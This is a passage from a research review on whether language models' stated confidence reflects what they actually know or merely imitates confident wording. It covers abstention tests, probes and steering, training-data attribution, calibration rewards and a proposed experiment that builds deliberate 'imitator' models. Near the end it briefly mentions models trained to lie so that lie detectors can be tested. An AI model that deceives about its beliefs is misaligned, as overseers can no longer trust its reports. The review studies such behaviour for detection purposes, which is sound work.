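| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

With a second question set included, the gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for confidence labels and from −0.06 to +0.14 for calibrated token probability. For numbers from 0 to 100, it ranged from −0.05 to +0.25. The pattern held under a more neutral prompt that didn't warn about unanswerable questions, even though GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

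A gap alone doesn't show that confidence reflects something other than truth. Model B, from the example with 1,000 questions, is perfectly calibrated and writes 0.9 when it recalls an answer and 0.5 when it doesn't. If it abstains whenever it would write 0.5, its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74. Its gap of 0.26 is as large as Gemma 4's, even though its confidence is fully grounded.

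### Two explanations of the gap

Kumaran compares two accounts. In both, the model abstains when its confidence c falls below a threshold:

truth signal only: c = z_T + noise

added component: c = z_T + z_D

Here z_T is the model's evidence that the answer is right, and z_D is a readiness to stand by the answer that has nothing to do with whether it is right. To tell them apart, Kumaran used calibrated token probability p as a stand-in for z_T, fitted a straight line and kept the remainder r:

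c = α + β · p + r

Let r be what remains of stated confidence after removing token probability. According to Kumaran, r should predict neither correctness nor abstention if confidence is only a truth signal, but should predict abstention alone if confidence has an added component. For confidence labels, r predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Removing stated confidence from token probability instead left a remainder that predicted both (0.63 and 0.69).

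The effect varied widely. When token probability was removed on SimpleQA, Gemma 4's confidence labels kept about 90% of their power to predict abstention, but GPT-4o's kept only 17%.

In several cases, a higher remainder went with lower accuracy, and Kumaran treats this reversal as strong evidence against the truth-signal account. Some of the reversal is probably an artefact. If a model writes nearly the same figure every time, subtracting a multiple of p leaves a remainder that mostly falls as p rises. More than 98% of the numbers Gemma 4 gave on the second question set were 100. The remainder's AUROC for correctness there was 0.215, close to 1 minus token probability's 0.79. The same artefact would make the remainder look worse at predicting abstention, so it can't explain the main result.

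A bigger problem is that the truth-signal account also predicts the main result. In that account, the model abstains when its confidence, including noise, is below the threshold. Noise that lowers confidence therefore makes abstention more likely, so the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The remainder would predict neither abstention nor correctness only if the noise affected the rating but not the decision.

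Such noise could be a mistaken belief. If a model misremembers which state renewed Mike Tyson's boxing licence, it will rate "California" highly and also stand by it. This shared effect would show up in the remainder if token probability didn't capture it, but the model would still be estimating, badly, whether its answer is right. So the analysis shows that something unrelated to truth influences both ratings and decisions, but it doesn't show whether that influence is a readiness to commit or a faulty estimate.

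Changing the stakes could separate the two. A higher penalty for mistakes should make a model less ready to commit to an answer, but it doesn't make the answer any less likely to be right. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly changed as penalties rose. This would favour the faulty estimate if the models' decisions had changed, but they hardly did. A better test would use the thresholds from Phase 4 of *Causal Evidence*, which did change decisions. If stated confidence fell whenever the prompt gave a higher threshold, it would reflect readiness to commit.

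### Reasoning models and steering in Gemma 4

The gap also appeared in four models that reason before they answer, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The cause is harder to identify in these models because Kumaran included their written reasoning in both the request for confidence and the later decision, so a remark such as "I'm fairly sure" could influence both. Token probability is also a poor stand-in for evidence in these models, because it is often close to 1 once the model has reached an answer in its reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

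Kumaran then trained probes on Gemma 4's internal state just after its answer. The probes predicted whether Gemma would later commit to the answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some gap is expected, because the network itself produces the decision, but the answer's correctness depends on facts outside it. The timing is more informative than the gap, because the decision was largely predictable before Gemma had received the request to commit or abstain. Probes on its state at the end of the question, before it had answered, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68.

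To test causation, Kumaran built one steering direction from answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from answers with high and low token probability. Removing the overlap left a direction specific to stated confidence:

v = v_stated − (v_stated · u) · u

where u is the token-probability direction scaled to length 1. Steering towards low confidence along v made Gemma abstain more often on 200 new questions. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma seldom abstained to begin with. The direction specific to token probability also changed abstention. Kumaran doesn't conclude that the stated figure causes the decision, only that both draw on a shared internal state.

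A model's stated confidence can therefore reflect an internal state that can influence what the model does, yet still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. For Gemma 4, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53.

### Would a consistent imitator act on its number?

Model C bases its stated confidence on the type of question, writing 0.9 for capitals and 0.5 for battles. If it answers every question about capitals and abstains on every question about battles, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, and its gap is 0.26, the same as Model B's.

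Models seem to base some of their choices on how hard a question looks. In Ackerman (2025), *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, models could answer each question themselves or delegate it to a teammate whose record they had seen. Ackerman never asked for a confidence rating, so any self-knowledge had to show in the models' choices. After accounting for visible features of the question, the correlation between a model's choice and whether it had answered correctly in an earlier test never exceeded about 0.3. The correlation with the spread of its earlier token probabilities reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Visible signs of difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well, and nearly 30% of the signs with a significant effect affected delegation in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more questions with numeric answers, although they were better than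 average at them.

A consistent imitator can even have a larger gap than a grounded model. Take Model G from the bridge example, whose stated confidence that the bridge needs repair depends on the letterhead but not on the sensor's error rates. Suppose a wrong answer costs 5 points, so the model should say "needs repair" only if it is at least 83% sure:

| Version | Correct confidence | Model G writes | Model G's choice |
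|---|---|---|---|
| Note, original percentages | 80% | 80% | Abstains |
| Official report, original percentages | 80% | 90% | Answers |
| Note, swapped percentages | 20% | 80% | Abstains |
| Official report, swapped percentages | 20% | 90% | Answers |

The letterhead determines both the model's stated confidence and whether it abstains. Its choices always match that confidence, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. But the bridge is no more likely to need repair when the report is official, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.5. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.5.

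An evaluator can detect Model G by changing the evidence and recording both responses. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 2 points, the model should answer when it is more than 67% sure. Swapping the percentages in the note should change its choice from answering to abstaining, but Model G answers both times. A model's choice sometimes follows the evidence better than its stated confidence does. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, for example, Qwen3-4B was wrongly certain about the unsettled stories far less often when it could say "I don't know" than when it had to give a score.

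## Tracing stated confidence to training

In the tests so far, researchers start with a finished model and try to infer what its confidence figures depend on. Researchers with access to training can investigate this more directly by searching the model's training data for the texts that shaped a figure, or by training a model on confidence labels they choose and testing what its figures depend on afterwards.

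### From a figure back to training texts

The search is only possible for the few models whose developers publish their training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, developed a method for it called TracVC. They applied it mainly to the open OLMo models, using about 4,800 questions from five datasets. The method has four steps:

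1. The model answers a question, such as who escaped from Alcatraz. A second request asks for the probability that the answer is right.
2. A search engine finds the ten training texts that share the most distinctive words with the question and answer, and the ten that share the most with the confidence request and the figure.
3. The researchers calculate a *gradient* for each text and for the model's exchange. A gradient records how small changes to the model's word embeddings would make a text easier or harder to predict. If two gradients point the same way, training on one text also makes the other more likely.
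4. They compare each of the ten content texts with each of the ten confidence texts and count which has the gradient closer to that of the exchange.

They call the result *content groundness*:

ratio = pairs won by the content text / pairs won by the confidence text

| Model | Ratio | Pairs won by content texts | Ratio with the figure left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
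| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth suggest that OLMo2-13B may mimic expressions of certainty, because texts with confidence wording more often had the greater influence. But 44% is close to an even split, and when they averaged the influence of each set of ten texts, the content texts had more influence in OLMo2-13B too. Their conclusion that larger models are no better grounded than smaller ones rests on a single model of 13 billion parameters.

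They acknowledge several other limits. A search by word overlap misses relevant texts that use different words. Gradient estimates are noisy and sometimes predict poorly how the model would change if developers retrained it without a given text. A single text, such as a forum post that discusses Alcatraz and says how sure the writer is, can also belong to both categories.

A more basic problem is that the stated figure hardly affects the method's result. Leaving it out of the calculation barely changed the ratios, which Xia, Schoenegger and Roth take as a sign of robustness. But a measure that gives nearly the same result without the figure can't explain why the model wrote 0.95 and not 0.55. Texts with confidence wording may have taught the model only that such a request calls for a number between 0 and 1. Even Model B, whose confidence is grounded in what it recalls, has to learn that format.

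One could isolate the confidence figure by computing the gradient for a reply that states 0.9 and subtracting the gradient for the same reply with 0.5. The shared format would largely cancel out, leaving the training texts that push the figure up or down.

### GPT-3's confidence in arithmetic

Researchers can avoid the search by training a model on labels they choose, because they then know what the labels contain. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic problems, mostly addition and subtraction, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on that narrow type of problem, such as adding two three-digit numbers. They recognised that such a label can be wrong for a particular problem. For example, an answer of 100 to "10 × 10" would get a low label if GPT-3 failed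 at most two-digit multiplications. A model that learned these labels perfectly would behave like Model C, whose confidence depends only on the type of question.

They then tested GPT-3 on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
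|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability, without training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The constant that did best in training | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence did much better than a constant on the first set. On the second set, it did no better than a constant and clearly worse than token probability.

To see whether GPT-3 had only learned simple signs of difficulty, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a small statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3's stated confidence scored 0.127 against the small model's 0.177 on multiplication and division (lower is better), but only 0.290 against 0.297 on questions with several right answers. GPT-3's scores here differ from those in the main results, so only the gaps within this comparison are informative. They fairly conclude that these features can't fully explain GPT-3's performance,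 but the second gap is tiny, and a longer list of features might have closed both.

Another of their results is better evidence against imitation of human wording. They replaced labels such as "low" and "high" with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", and the training worked slightly better. People don't use "sam" to express confidence, so GPT-3 can't have learned that use from ordinary text. It also did almost as well with 50 examples in the prompt as after the full training, which suggests it already had some internal measure of difficulty and only had to learn to report it.

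### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method, RLCR, uses

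reward = z − (c − z)²

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

Under RLCR, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. The reward also rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *CALIBER* points out that without the accuracy term, a model could earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration, including on unfamiliar kinds of question, while accuracy stayed high.

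Whether this reward leads to grounded confidence depends on the training questions. Suppose developers trained on the 1,000 questions about capitals and battles from the earlier example. Model A, which always writes 0.7, would average a reward of 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. Models B and C would both average 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53. The reward therefore discourages writing a constant, but it doesn't favor checking whether the model recalls the answer if the type of question predicts success equally well.

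Model B earns more reward than Model C only when the training includes questions on which Model C's shortcut fails, such as the capitals of small island territories. On these questions, Model B earns 0.25 on average and Model C earns 0.09. If they make up 1% of the training set, Model B's overall advantage is only 0.0016. Developers who want grounded confidence would have to include many such questions on purpose, for instance about obscure facts in easy subjects and well-known facts in hard ones.

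The training target for confidence also matters. Some methods reward the model when its stated confidence matches the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. Right and wrong attempts then have the same target, so the model has no incentive to adjust its confidence to the particular answer it gave. *CALIBER* uses that target only for confidence stated before the reasoning, when there is no answer to judge yet.

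### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A model can also learn something other than what its labels measure. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, defining accuracy as the probability a model gave to the correct option. On topics held back from training, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04 for the untrained models' stated figures and 0.73 for the trained predictions. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers read the trained predictions from an added output layer, not from text.

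On topics unlike those in training, the predictions followed the model's *consistency* more closely than its accuracy. Consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Accuracy and consistency usually agree, but not when the model puts most of its probability on a wrong option. For example, if it puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of three others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

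| Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems, whereas the medical questions came from different specialties. To check that arithmetic itself wasn't the cause, Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, where their confidence followed consistency. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine also followed consistency on arithmetic.

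Accuracy-based confidence is like that of an outside observer who has watched the model perform. It is a very detailed version of Model C's knowledge, useful for familiar questions but not transferable to unfamiliar ones. Confidence that follows consistency is grounded in the model's own state and does transfer, but it stays high when the model makes the same mistake every time. It can also be too high in general. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to report their consistency directly became overconfident. Converting consistency to observed accuracy before training reduced the overconfidence.

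### What the training changes inside a model

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of confidence training in a model's internal states. Their reward was 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out. Training reduced expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. A model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model must have learned to tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones.

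Before training, the model's internal state at the confidence figure led mostly to high numbers, whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, it led to low numbers for many wrong answers. The internal states otherwise stayed similar, and the model's predictions changed mainly at the tokens of the confidence figure. Guo and colleagues conclude that the training sharpened a signal the model already had. Their results suggest that most of the change was in how the model reports its confidence, but they don't show what the existing signal measured. It could be the difficulty of the question more than the quality of the answer.

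Stated confidence may still leave out useful information after training. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared RLCR with a separate estimator that predicts from the question and reply whether the answer is right. Earlier studies had favoured stated confidence in such comparisons, but Xu, Wang and colleagues argue that the estimators in those studies may have been overfitted. When they trained their own estimator for too long, its Brier score on unfamiliar questions worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. With shorter training, it beat RLCR's stated confidence by 0.161 in AUROC on familiar questions and by 0.078 on unfamiliar ones.

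They take this as evidence that a model's internal representations contain more information about correctness than its stated confidence does. But their estimator is a whole language model with its own training, and it works from the text, so it is closer to an outside predictor than to a probe. Its advantage could come from judging answers well, without any information private to the model that wrote them.

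### Confidence labels that change the reasoning

Training a model's stated confidence can also change the rest of its reply. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on school arithmetic, using the share of correct answers in ten attempts as the confidence label. They scored only the stated confidence and left the reasoning and answer unconstrained, but the share of replies in which the model checked its own work, with phrases such as "recalculate", rose from under 1.5% to 20%. Low-confidence replies also became much longer.

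The title overstates the finding. The model writes its confidence figure after its reasoning, so a low figure can't have triggered the checks. More probably, the training changed some internal state that affects both the figure and the checks.

As a control, Jang and colleagues trained another version on random labels:

| Version | Calibration error | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
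| Before training | 0.21 | 68.7% | 227 |
| Random labels | about 0.11 | 69.2% | 239 |
| Correct labels | 0.06 | 71.3% | 289 |

Most of the extra length depended on correct labels, so the additional reasoning wasn't just a side effect of training. But about two thirds of the improvement in calibration also occurred with random labels, which contained no information about the answers. Training with random labels probably helped by making the model state very high confidence less often. Jang and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the model trained this way, which would show whether its confidence had become any more informative.

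Similar training on Gemma 3 4B had a less certain outcome. The version preregistered in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* failed, and the training worked only after the researchers removed a filter on the training data. The paper also warns that a more informative confidence figure doesn't show that the model's underlying self-knowledge has changed.

### Students that copy their teachers

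Researchers can see most clearly how much the confidence labels matter by changing them and nothing else. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions many times and state its confidence. They then trained new copies of the base model on the replies. For one copy, they replaced Qwen's confidence figures with a probe's estimates, for another they used the share of sampled answers that agreed, and for a third they kept the original figures.

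Each student's confidence was closest to its own teacher's. The contrast was greatest in the quarter of cases where Qwen's original figure most exceeded the probe's estimate. In those cases, the student trained on the probe's estimates differed from them by 0.16 on average, while the student trained on Qwen's original figures differed from the probe's estimates by 0.59. On other sets of factual questions, both students got about 28% of answers right, but the calibration error was 0.113 for the probe's student and 0.522 for the other.

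More accurate labels didn't necessarily produce a better student. Labels based on Qwen's observed accuracy were closer to the truth on the training questions than the probe's estimates, yet the student trained on them had a calibration error of 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn to reproduce the probe's estimates because they come from the model's own internal state, but must memorise any variation in accuracy that this state doesn't reflect, which doesn't help it on new questions. None of their methods eliminated high confidence in consistent mistakes. When the model gave the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, every source of confidence still averaged between 0.65 and 0.89.

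Developers can also accidentally train a model to copy confidence. In *on-policy distillation*, a student learns to match a teacher that is often the same model with extra help, such as the solution in its prompt. The extra help justifies the teacher's near-certainty, but the student learns to state the same confidence without that help. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B in tasks that use software tools. Average confidence rose from 0.971 to 0.996. The probability that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because almost every answer now had the same stated confidence.

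On these tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed at about 32 points because both rose, although Zhang, Peng and colleagues say that this training makes overconfidence worse. The loss of discrimination is the stronger finding. When they replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts, the probability recovered to 0.555.

### Building a known imitator

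No published study seems to have built a model known to imitate its confidence and then checked which tests detect the imitation. The random-label model and the students of overconfident teachers come close, but their developers mostly measured calibration and discrimination. Another check by Xi and colleagues shows why such a study would be useful. When they changed the order of multiple-choice options, the original model's confidence varied less than that of the probe's student, with standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.036. The original model looked steadier only because it wrote about 0.9 for nearly every answer.

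Invented facts would make a proper experiment possible. Researchers could teach a model the capitals and battles of imaginary countries, leaving half the facts in each subject untaught. With two options per question, the model might get 90% of the taught facts right and 50% of the others. They would then train two add-ons that operate only when the model rates an answer, so that both versions give identical answers. One add-on learns labels that follow what the model was taught, and the other learns labels that follow the subject:

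| Question | Grounded version's label | Imitator's label |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, taught | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Capital, untaught | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Battle, taught | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Battle, untaught | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The grounded version and the imitator should get the same scores on a benchmark of taught capitals and untaught battles. Testers who don't know which is which would then apply the methods from the earlier sections, such as new formats, swapped answers, outside predictors and changes to internal states. With ten grounded versions and ten imitators, the researchers could count how many imitators each test correctly identified and how many grounded versions it mislabeled as imitators. Each imitator should use a different shortcut, such as the length or tone of the question, so that testers can't succeed just by checking whether confidence varies with the subject.

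The researchers would first have to confirm that each imitator is imitating. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the same issue about models trained to lie so that researchers can test lie detectors. None of the open models it surveyed came with good enough evidence that the model held the belief it was supposed to be hiding. Confidence labels don't guarantee what a model learns either, since Yax and colleagues' models learned to follow consistency from labels that measured accuracy. In the proposed experiment, the researchers can check by comparing each model's confidence on taught and untaught capitals. The difference should be 0.4 for a fully grounded version and zero for a pure imitator. If an imitator's difference is 0.05, it is about one eighth grounded, and the researchers can take that into account.

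Training a student model on another model's confidence figures would be simpler but would produce a less reliable imitator. Models tend to learn the same facts, so the borrowed figures would often match the student's own knowledge. The researchers could avoid this by teaching the two models different invented facts, but then the figures would follow no pattern the student could detect, and it would have to memorise them. Its confidence on new questions could depend on almost anything.

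An imitator made this way would also have learned a single shortcut in brief training, whereas ordinary models pick up their habits from vast amounts of text. A test might detect this imitator but miss imitation in an ordinary model. Researchers could better approximate how ordinary models learn by training a small model from scratch on text whose writers always sound sure about capitals and doubtful about battles, whether or not they are right.
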